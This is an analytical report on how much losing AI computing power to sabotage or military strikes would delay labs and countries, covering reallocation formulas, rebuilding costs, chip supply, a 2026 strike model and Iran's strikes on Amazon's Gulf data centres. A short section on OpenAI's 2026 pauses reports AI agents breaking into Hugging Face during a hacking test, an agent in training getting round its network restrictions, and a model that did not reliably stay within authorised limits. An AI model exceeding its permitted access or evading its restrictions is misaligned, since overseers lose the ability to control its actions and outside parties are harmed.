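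A lab that lost computing power could protect its research by turning customers away. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of its Claude models cost at most another $640 million. If Anthropic had stopped serving both groups, it could have lost about a third of its compute without cutting its research. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, so it could have lost about half.

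The lab would lose a lot of revenue by doing this. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and that revenue helps pay for the chips. Anthropic also says its customers already want more compute than it has. A company might manage to refuse customers for a few weeks, but it seems unlikely to do so for a year without government money.

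### The reallocation threshold

If a lab uses a share *s* of national compute and would receive a share *r* of whatever survives a loss, the country could lose up to a fraction *L* = 1 − *s*/*r* of its compute and still keep the lab fully supplied.

- Before the loss, the lab has *s* of the original stock.
- After the loss, 1 − *L* of the original stock survives.
- The lab's new amount is *r* × (1 − *L*).
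- It has at least its old amount if *r* × (1 − *L*) ≥ *s*, which means *L* ≤ 1 − *s*/*r*.

For a lab with 20% of national compute that receives 90% of the survivors, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 78%. The result changes a good deal with both numbers:

| Lab's original share | Lab gets 90% of survivors | Lab gets 50% | Lab gets 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 78% | 60% | 20% |
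| 40% | 56% | 20% | impossible |

The formula doesn't depend on whose chips the attack destroyed. If a rival disabled exactly the 20% that the lab used, the lab would need a quarter of the remaining chips to replace them. Everyone else would go from 80% of the original stock to 60%, which would be painful but imaginable. At the 78% threshold, all other users, including other labs, banks, advertisers and government departments, would share 2.2% of the original stock, about one thirty-sixth of what they had.

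So the high percentages in the first column describe something close to wartime rationing, and they apply to only one lab. If a country wanted to keep two labs with 20% each, the thresholds in the bottom row would apply.

If the United States had lost about 91% of its computing power, a single American lab with 90% of what remained would still have had about a twelfth of the original American total, as much as all Chinese companies together. Concentrating a country's remaining chips in one lab is a powerful response in theory, and a rival that feared one American lab above all others would have to take it into account.

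The formula leaves out most of the difficulties. For example, it treats every surviving chip as usable. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's engineers would have to adapt training code written for Trainium before using Nvidia chips from another company. China's experience suggests that this can take a lot of work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to help them move their code from Nvidia's software to its own, and that many Chinese developers run finished models on Huawei chips but save their Nvidia chips for large training runs.

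If the lab could use only half of the surviving chips, the threshold for a 20% lab would fall from 78% to 1 − 0.2/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 56%. The one-half figure is a guess, and nobody has published a good estimate. The usable fraction would be smaller if many of the chips were at small sites without fast links, because those sites would suit experiments better than pre-training.

A lab may also be unable to move some of its compute to research, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

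A lab that pays enough can acquire a great deal of compute from a competitor without government help. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which builds rival models. Epoch AI estimated the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025. The deal has evidently grown, because Anthropic reported in its filing that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which is expected in December. The deal is weaker evidence that a lab can do this quickly, since full delivery will have taken at least seven months, and the seller had chips it was willing to rent out.

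After an attack, other users might not be willing to give up their computing power to a lab that had lost its own. Many of them hold long contracts, and so do the labs. Anthropic can't leave most of its large agreements unless the supplier breaks them, and several require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that also sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Each would have to decide whether to give computing power to Anthropic or keep it for its own products.

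A government could try to overrule these contracts. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials and facilities. If the president used it to give one company's rented chips to a competitor, the decision would probably be challenged in court, although a court might rule quickly, or defer to the president, after an attack on American soil.

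### What a tenfold cut would do to research

If reallocation failed, a lab would have much less computing power. A tenfold cut would have left OpenAI with about 174,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly what it had in May 2024, when it probably began training GPT-4.5. A company in that position could still train a large model, but its research would slow down and it would be competing against labs with 2025 levels of compute.

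How much a shortage of compute would slow a lab depends on whether its researchers can make up for it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, extra researchers are useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without more cars. When it is well above one, clever researchers can replace a good part of the compute, for example by choosing fewer and better experiments.

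Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labs can substitute researchers for compute. In the basic model, the two are substitutes. The other model accounts for the growth of frontier models, which raises the compute needed for near-full-size experiments each year. In that model, compute and researchers are complements, so neither is much use without the other. Four companies over one decade provide too little data to settle which model is right.

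For example, suppose compute and researchers matter equally at the start, all the researchers stay, and compute falls to a tenth of its original level for one year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed after the cut | Progress made in 12 months | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (people replace much of the compute) | 43% | 5.2 months' worth | 6.8 months |
| 1 (in between) | 32% | 3.8 months' worth | 8.2 months |
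| 0 (people replace none of it) | 10% | 1.2 months' worth | 10.8 months |

The figure for an elasticity of 2 comes from averaging the square roots of the two inputs and squaring the result: (½ × √0.1 + ½ × √1)² ≈ 0.43. For an elasticity of 1 it is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Equal weights are generous to the lab, since frontier labs spend enormous sums on compute. If compute had a weight of 80%, the speed in the top row would fall to about 21%.

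In this example, a lab whose compute is cut tenfold loses seven to eleven months of research, which is more than half a year even if its researchers are good at working with fewer chips. A smaller cut does much less harm. If the lab lost half its compute for a year, research in the same three cases would run at 73%, 71% and 50% of its normal speed, and the lab would lose about three, three and a half, and six months.

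These are losses of ideas and methods. The lab also has less computing power to train and run its next model. However, it can learn from whatever its competitors publish, which the example ignores.

### China's labs work with much less

Chinese labs do frontier work with little compute. American export controls have limited what they can buy since October 2022, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI used more compute than all Chinese companies combined owned.

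Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay that draws on conversations with AI policy specialists, estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in compute over China and equates this with a lead of one to two years. That estimate fits the growth of training runs if compute alone determines the lead. Frontier runs grow about fivefold a year, so a lab with a tenth of the compute reaches a given size of run about 17 months later.

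The measured lag is shorter. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since 2023 Chinese models had reached a given score seven months after American ones on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2.6 times. Either compute matters less than the simple arithmetic implies, or something else has been helping the Chinese labs.

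Labs that are behind can copy the leaders, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu say that followers also learn from published papers and rumours. A Chinese lab can use all of these methods because American labs, with ten times the compute, stay ahead of it.

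The relevance of the Chinese case to a sabotaged American lab therefore depends on whether other labs were hit too. If a rival disabled one lab's campuses, that lab could follow the others as the Chinese labs do, and might stay within months of them on a fraction of its old compute. If the whole country lost most of its compute, no lab would be ahead for the others to copy. The seven months would then be a poor guide, and the tenfold example above would be a better one.

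The size of the Chinese labs' handicap is also uncertain. Ownership figures overstate it because the labs also use rented and smuggled chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. But national totals understate the handicap, because China spreads its compute over dozens of developers.

Export controls also cut Chinese companies' access to chips gradually. The companies saw the controls coming, bought chips while they could, and had years to adapt their methods. A lab that lost its campus overnight would have no time to prepare or adapt.

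Having too little computing power has effects beyond the lag. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese lab, has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. Test scores also don't capture the limit Delaney pointed to, that a country with few chips may be unable to compete even if its models are equally good.

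### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has interrupted its own training, which comes closer to the sudden halt a rival would want to cause. In July 2026 a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

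A few days after the second date, on 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI scored it at 167 on the Capabilities Index, 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. The index has risen by about 14 points a year, so Astra was on trend, and one might conclude that a lab can stop for two weeks without falling behind.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because OpenAI was already testing Astra by 7 August. Any delay would be more likely to show in later models. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay would lower the score by only about half a point, far too little to detect in a score that rises in jumps when a company releases a model.

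More importantly, OpenAI kept its chips during the August pause and could use them for experiments or pre-training, though it hasn't published how it used them. New chips also kept arriving. A lab whose compute quadruples every year adds about 5% in two weeks. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, whereas a lab under attack would not know whether the next site was about to fail.

September's interruption was broader. After an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions on the 20th, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

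That episode is little evidence of how much compute a lab needs. It fits better with Delaney's worry that sabotage could leave the United States unable to trust its own models, because OpenAI lost a planned release over a question of trust while all its chips still worked.

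## How long lost computing power would hold a country back

A country that lost 90% of its AI chips today would have about as much compute as it had two years ago. A year from now it might be three months behind its planned level or still two years behind, depending mainly on whether the new chips it had planned to install kept arriving. Building times, costs and chip supply suggest that most would still arrive if the attack were an isolated one in peacetime, but few would in a war that stopped chip production.

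### Two formulas for the lag

Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles every *T* months, and the country suddenly loses a fraction *f* of it. The lag is the number of months this sets the country back on its planned path. With a lag of five months, the country has the compute it would otherwise have had five months earlier.

The assumption kindest to the country is that every new chip still arrives on schedule. If the stock just before the loss counts as 1:

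- After *t* months the country would have had 2^(*t*/*T*).
- It has 2^(*t*/*T*) − *f*, because nobody replaces the lost chips.
- It would have reached that amount *L* months earlier, so 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*) = 2^(*t*/*T*) − *f*.
- Therefore *L* = −*T* · log₂(1 − *f* · 2^(−*t*/*T*)).

The lag shrinks because the loss is a fixed number of chips while the planned total keeps doubling.

A more pessimistic assumption is that growth depends on what survives. Revenue from existing chips pays for many of the new ones, so a country that had lost half its chips might also buy half as many. Its stock would still double every *T* months, but from a lower starting point, so it would permanently lag its old path by *L* = *T* · log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months.

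With the seven-month doubling time from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the formulas give these lags in months:

| Share of compute lost | On the day of the loss | 6 months later, chips on schedule | 12 months later, chips on schedule | 24 months later, chips on schedule | At any time, if growth depends on survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
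| 90% | 23.3 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 23.3 |

The 23-month delay from a 90% loss of computing power is near the top of the one-to-two-year range that Astral Codex Ten gives for a tenfold difference.

The doubling time may be getting longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. Epoch AI put the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. The total stock has grown faster than sales since then because it started from so few chips, but its growth should slow towards that of sales. With *T* = 9, a 90% loss sets a country back 30 months on the day of the loss and leaves it nearly six months behind a year later.

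A country whose computing power grows slowly therefore takes longer to recover from a loss. China's share of the world's compute had been falling, so its stock was growing more slowly than the world's. If that stock doubled every 12 months, losing half of it would set China back 12 months at first, and a year later China would still be five months behind where it would have been. For a country whose stock doubles every seven months, the delay would be seven months at first and less than two a year later.

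The lag on the day of the loss also overstates the damage, because training and research depend on calculations done over many months. If the stock had always doubled at the same rate, the total done by month *t* would have been (*T*/ln 2) · 2^(*t*/*T*), and the loss reduces that total by *f* · *t*. With chips on schedule and 90% lost, the country does 47% fewer calculations over the next year than it had planned. Measured by all the calculations it has ever done, its lag starts at zero, rises to a peak of about four months around ten months after the loss, and then declines. For a 50% loss, the peak is about two months.

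### Why deliveries matter more than the first loss

The outcome would probably lie between the two assumptions, with only some of the planned chips arriving. If a share *q* of the planned additions arrives, the country has (1 − *f*) + *q* · (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) after *t* months. The surviving chips soon become a small part of this total, and the lag settles at *T* · log₂(1/*q*), which does not depend on the size of the first loss.

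These are the lags in months one year after the loss, again with a seven-month doubling time:

| Share lost at the start | All planned chips arrive | Three-quarters arrive | Half arrive | None arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 35.3 |

After a year, a country that lost a tenth of its chips and then received half of its planned additions would be further behind than one that lost nine-tenths and received all of its planned additions. When no chips arrive, the lag grows by a month every month.

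Critics of MAIM who say that a country can soon recover are therefore making a claim about *q*. Wildeford and Delaney are right about the loss of a single campus, as long as other construction continues. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is much stronger when sabotage, war or frightened investors also delay chips that have not yet arrived.

### How long rebuilding takes

The formula with chips on schedule assumes that the planned chips go into buildings already under construction elsewhere. It doesn't require rebuilding the lost sites, which would be additional construction.

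Rebuilding a very large site can take years. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the first building often opens long before the last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total facility power. The one-year figure is xAI's projection.

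The time depends on how much a lab has to replace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these waits:

- Renting chips worth less than $30 million takes almost no time.
- Buying chips worth $30 million to $1 billion takes about half a year.
- Building a data centre for around $3 billion takes one to two years.
- Building a very large one, or a power plant, for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

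A lab that lost a gigawatt campus would be delayed much longer if it insisted on a new one than if it could rent the computing power it needed from several owners. Nobody rents out a spare gigawatt, so the lab would have to rent smaller amounts and outbid other customers for them.

Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets and cites the property company JLL's figure of four years for the average national wait for power. A campus rebuilt on the same land might keep its old grid connection if the substation and lines had survived. The old site would then be the quickest place to rebuild, but a rival would already know its location. Repairing a damaged site could take far less time than rebuilding, so the repairs after Iran's strikes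 in the Gulf are relevant.

Rebuilding a lost campus would do little for the national total. If the campus held 3% of American compute and the national stock was doubling every seven months, then two years after the loss the same chips would make up about 0.3% of what the country had planned to have. Whether the country had recovered by the time a new campus was ready would depend mostly on whether its other building projects had continued. The wait would matter more to the lab that used the campus.

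Those other projects are already late. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes a white paper, written with the commodities firm Marex, that found a "delivery gap" between the sites companies announce and the sites they finish. Epoch AI's record provides a smaller check. When it introduced its hub, it expected five campuses to pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. By late November, no more than three of the sites it tracks had done so, based on its usual multipliers for cooling and other overheads.

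Ordinary lateness would have happened without an attack, so it doesn't count towards the lag, but it suggests that the industry has little slack. Replacing lost buildings would take electricians, transformers and grid connections away from planned ones, so a country that tried hard to rebuild might lower its *q*.

### What replacement costs and who would pay

Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A quarter of American compute uses roughly 6.5 gigawatts, so replacing that quarter would cost about $250 billion. Replacing half of American compute would cost about $500 billion.

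US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so that is more than $400 billion a year. Replacing a quarter of the country's compute would take about seven months of such spending, and replacing half would take about 14.

Replacing the lost compute would probably cost less than these figures. Chips keep getting more efficient while their cost per watt stays almost flat, so newer chips could replace the lost compute with less power and less money. Partial damage would also cost less to replace. An intact building would save the owner $12 billion a gigawatt, and intact chips would save $26 billion a gigawatt if another building had power and cooling for them.

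Private companies are less certain to keep paying. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. But in June it had found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or borrow, and borrowing gives lenders more say over how fast they build.

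PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warns investors that trillions of dollars of data centre investment carry growing geopolitical and security risk since Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf. Chip sales kept rising in the months after the strikes, but this is weak evidence about how investors would react to the loss of a gigawatt campus in the United States, because the strikes hit a few cloud sites abroad and much of the industry had already ordered its chips.

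Insurance would be one of the first problems. Ordinary property policies exclude acts of war, and if nobody could establish who had sabotaged a campus, its owner might spend years arguing over whether the exclusion applied. Lenders usually want a building insured before they finance it, so an attack on one campus could slow construction at many others, even if the rival did nothing more.

A government could act as insurer or lender. At $500 billion, replacing half of American compute would cost under 2% of one year's GDP, which a country could afford if it believed its survival depended on AI. Congress would still have to approve the money, and the months spent arguing would add to the lag.

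### Where the new chips would come from

Factories make new chips quickly relative to the existing stock. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, double what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom alone could replace a quarter of American computing power, equivalent to 7 to 9 million H100s, in about a year, and Nvidia sells more than Broadcom.

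Replacement chips would have to come out of other customers' orders, because suppliers can't add much capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. A lab that lost a campus might still get the chips it needed if it paid enough or had government support, but the country's total computing power would rise only if those chips came from foreign customers' orders.

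The United States could try to recover faster by keeping chips that would otherwise go abroad. About a quarter of the world's AI compute is in other countries. If a quarter of new chips also goes abroad and the government kept them all at home, American additions would rise by a third. If the country had lost half its compute, it would then return to the growth path it was on before the loss in about nine months, and move ahead of it after that. The plan would probably fail because the country would need buildings and power for a third more chips than it had planned for. Its allies would also be furious.

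These estimates assume that factories and shipping keep working. If a war over Taiwan stopped deliveries, the column for no arriving chips would apply, and even a country that had lost no computing power would fall another month behind its plan every month.

### A 2026 model of attacks on compute

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) estimates how much later each country would reach superintelligence if it lost compute. Delaney mentored its author on the project, so the model isn't independent support for Delaney's views.

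The model works with "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the calculations doubles the effective compute. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Set a target, the effective compute needed to train either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. The benchmarks come from the AI Futures Project.
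2. Project each country's compute up to that point. World growth comes from the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, and the division between and within countries comes mostly from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States restricts smuggling and foreign rentals.
3. Add progress in algorithms, using the AI Futures Project's model of how compute and research produce better software.
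4. Remove some of the compute and measure how much later the country reaches the target.

In the model, a one-off loss of 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute hardly changes the date if the supply of new chips is unaffected, as expected from the formula for chips arriving on schedule.

Cutting off chip production delays a country far more than destroying its existing chips. In the model, losing chip manufacturing removes over 90% of future compute for years, and the largest delay is nearly ten times the largest from destroying chips alone. Lost production also causes longer delays in the simple arithmetic. A country that loses no chips but receives only a tenth of its planned additions is ten months behind after a year and 17 months behind after two. A late attack has less effect because the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

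Doing both at once doesn't raise the peak much, but it keeps the attack effective for longer. The longest delays come from the most extreme scenario, which also removes 90% of the new compute that comes online each month, indefinitely.

The length of the delay depends heavily on when the attack happens. In one run, the leading lab loses 90% of its present and future compute, and chip production is also hit. An early attack then delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while an attack just before training would have finished delays it by six months. No scenario produces a delay of more than three years for attacks in the last year before superintelligence. The overall estimate is a delay of one to five years.

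That complicates the case both for and against MAIM. A delay of one to five years could give governments enough time to agree on the rules that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. But the rival would have to strike early to get the longer delays, before there was much evidence that the project was dangerous. It would also have to attack several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, which the author considers almost infeasible for China.

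The count of sites is probably too low, since Epoch AI's data leave out many of the smaller ones. This doesn't affect the delays, because in the model they depend on the share of compute lost.

### What happens when the survivors go to one lab

In the model, the government can nearly cancel the effect of the combined attack by giving the leading lab 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all compute built afterwards, which the lab uses entirely for research. When attacks hit only production, this policy can leave the lab further along than it would have been without any attack.

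Reallocating a country's compute to one lab could offset a long halt in chip deliveries. If a lab had 20% of the country's compute and the country lost no chips, raising the lab's share to 90% would multiply its supply by 4.5. At a seven-month doubling time, that is equal to about 15 months of growth, so deliveries would have to stop completely for about 15 months before the lab fell behind its old path. If the lab could use only half of the chips it received, the gain would be equal to about eight months of growth.

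The gain from pooling compute counts as an effect of the attack only if the government would not have pooled it anyway. A state that had already centralised its chips would have no reserve of unpooled chips, so it would bear the whole loss.

The model also assumes the transfer happens in the same month as the attack. Contracts, lawsuits and incompatible chips would delay it, and the leading lab's lag would be at its worst during those months. A lab that waited six months for the chips after a 90% loss would already have gone through the steepest part of the recovery without them.

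### Whether better software would make up the difference

The three-year ceiling depends heavily on software. The author assumes an "intelligence explosion", similar to Hendrycks and Khoja's recursion, in which a country needs fewer and fewer chips, and acknowledges that the conclusion holds only if this assumption does.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. They study the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR: the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve according to

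d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Over time, algorithms then improve at a rate of λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do algorithms, and so does the time horizon.

The same equations apply to a one-off loss of chips. At first, the lab still has all its algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, and the compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold, so compute accounts for 56% of the combined growth. A lab with 90% less compute would therefore be about 13 months behind in capability at first, rather than 23. The advantage of having kept its algorithms then fades within months, because the lab has fewer chips to find new ones with. In the end, its lag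 in capability equals its lag in compute.

Under these assumptions, software neither removes the country's lag nor lengthens it. The lag shrinks to a few months if chips keep arriving, but better algorithms can't eliminate it if they don't.

The evidence for this is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the compute was used. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the result decisive. It supports the link between compute and time horizon, but provides little evidence on whether AI researchers could find better algorithms without more chips, which the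 equations assume is impossible.

Their forecast does show how much longer a delay a lasting slowdown causes than a single loss of computing power. OpenAI's spending plans imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On those plans, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implied. When growth halves, the lag increases by half a month for every month the slowdown lasts.

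Even the AI Futures Project's model, which supplies the software half of the strike model, is very sensitive to compute. In one run, compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, and full automation of coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the delay is only about a year, because the lab already has most of the chips it needs by then.

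The model's usual version multiplies all the compute ever used for training by the efficiency of today's algorithms. This treats a new algorithm as if it improved calculations done years ago, so in the model a lab that loses its chips keeps progressing almost as if it still had them. Without that shortcut, cutting a lab's research compute tenfold and holding it there makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight. That is within the range that the elasticities of substitution gave for a tenfold cut.

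At that speed, the last year of progress before superintelligence would take six years, a delay of five. If the strike model keeps the shortcut, its ceiling of three years is too low for an attack that continues to remove new chips. The correction matters much less for a one-off loss, because the lab's compute would recover.

### Whether investment would continue

The model's other large assumption is that the country keeps spending as planned. The author expects attacks to frighten private investors and insurers, and treats the results as the case where a government pays whatever it takes to keep the original schedule. In the earlier notation, *q* stays at 1 unless the attacker itself destroys production or new sites.

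Without that commitment, the small delays from one-off losses grow. If a 50% loss deterred a quarter of planned investment, the country would be four months behind after a year instead of under two, and the lag would settle at about three months. If it deterred half, the lag would stay at seven months until spending recovered. Losing chip production would set the country back much further, but the extra months would matter to a rival trying to delay a leader that is only a few months ahead.

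Investors might instead spend more after an attack. Governments and companies would see that a rival considered AI worth a war, and some of them would build more. The planned path would then no longer be the right comparison, and the country could end up with more compute than if it had not been attacked.

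## What strikes and outages have done to cloud data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf in 2026 are the best evidence so far of what happens after a state strikes data centres. They put two Amazon regions out of action. More than six months later, Amazon had fully restored neither, but most customers had their programs running again elsewhere by then. Accidental software failures, by contrast, have stopped services around the world for hours or days without damaging a building. Nobody has reported that any of these events interrupted the training of a frontier model, so they provide evidence about repair and redundancy but no direct evidence about the pace of AI progress.

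### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to Amazon's first notice, published by 404 Media, the fire department cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. A day later, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

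Two of the Emirati region's three availability zones, which are supposed to back each other up, went down. The third kept running, with problems in some services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists failures in Amazon's basic services for renting servers, storing files and running databases. Three large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing app Careem all reported disruption. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* says nearly 60 Amazon services went down. Other counts exceed 100, but they include services that only slowed or became unreliable.

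Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude, but Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

The AWS region in Bahrain lost only one zone at first, but a second failed a few weeks later and took the whole region offline. *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), from the networking company Alkira, records trouble in Bahrain from about 23 March, whereas Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) dates the second failure to April.

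The attacks resumed in July, after a June agreement to end the war broke down. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026) reported the claim in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* but could not verify it. Bloomberg later compared Iranian photographs with European satellite images and found damage at two sites. According to the headline of Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, the images confirm that Iran destroyed the data centres, but the analyst cited in the article said they did not reveal the extent of the damage.

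### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone. AWS's *Now Open*, which announced the Bahrain region, presented the region's three zones as a way for Middle Eastern organisations to keep working through a disaster. The Emirati region lost two zones within about a day, which caused two different problems.

Cloud companies rarely build enough spare capacity in a region to survive the loss of two zones, because that takes much more capacity than surviving the loss of one. As an illustration, suppose a region has three zones, each running 30 units of work with capacity for 45. If one zone fails, the other two can run all 90 units. If two fail, the last can run only 45, and half the work stops. To survive the loss of two, each zone would need capacity for all 90 units, so the company would have to build 270 units in total instead of 135.

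The other problem is that copies must agree. Databases that keep a copy in each of three zones commonly accept a change only after two copies have recorded it. This rule stops the copies from diverging if the link between zones breaks and each side keeps running on its own. When two zones are down, the remaining copy can't accept changes, even if it is intact. Baxtel, a data centre directory, quotes Amazon as reporting that its storage service also had high failure rates for moving data in and out once two zones were down.

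Other services failed because they relied on Amazon's storage and one of its databases, so Amazon made restoring those two its priority, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

Bahrain was a partial test of Amazon's design under the condition it was intended for, the loss of one zone. On 2 March some services there were recovering after moving their traffic to the other zones, according to an Amazon notice relayed by the outage tracker IsDown (2026). But when the software company Kong was trying to move its own product's traffic, it found that critical Amazon services in the region were not responding (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

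The more basic weakness of a zone design is that it depends on failures being mostly unrelated. Zones in a region are far enough apart to avoid the same fire or flood, but one war can damage several of them. The Emirati defence ministry counted 137 missiles and 209 drones fired at the country on the day before the first Amazon site was hit. After the Bahrain losses, Amazon said the damage had exceeded what its regional and multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

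### Moving work to other continents

On the afternoon of 1 March, the software company Red Hat first advised its customers to move their work to another zone, according to *AWS Outage* (2026), the log it kept for them. Just over 27 hours later, it advised them to restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe. Amazon suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, in notices that Sentivel relayed. Amazon later said that many of its Bahrain customers were already operating from other parts of the world, and by September it said the same of most customers in the Emirates.

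The harm was mostly local. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, describes the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier Amazon software failures. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes of global disruption, but nearly all the affected businesses he names are in the Gulf, so Chan's description seems more accurate.

Some customers could not move their work elsewhere. Christian points out that many banks, hospitals and government agencies must by law keep their data in their own country, so they had to wait while the local sites were down. Others had no copy of their data anywhere else. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. In September Amazon acknowledged that this data was lost for good, as was data held only in the Emirati zone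 that drones hit first.

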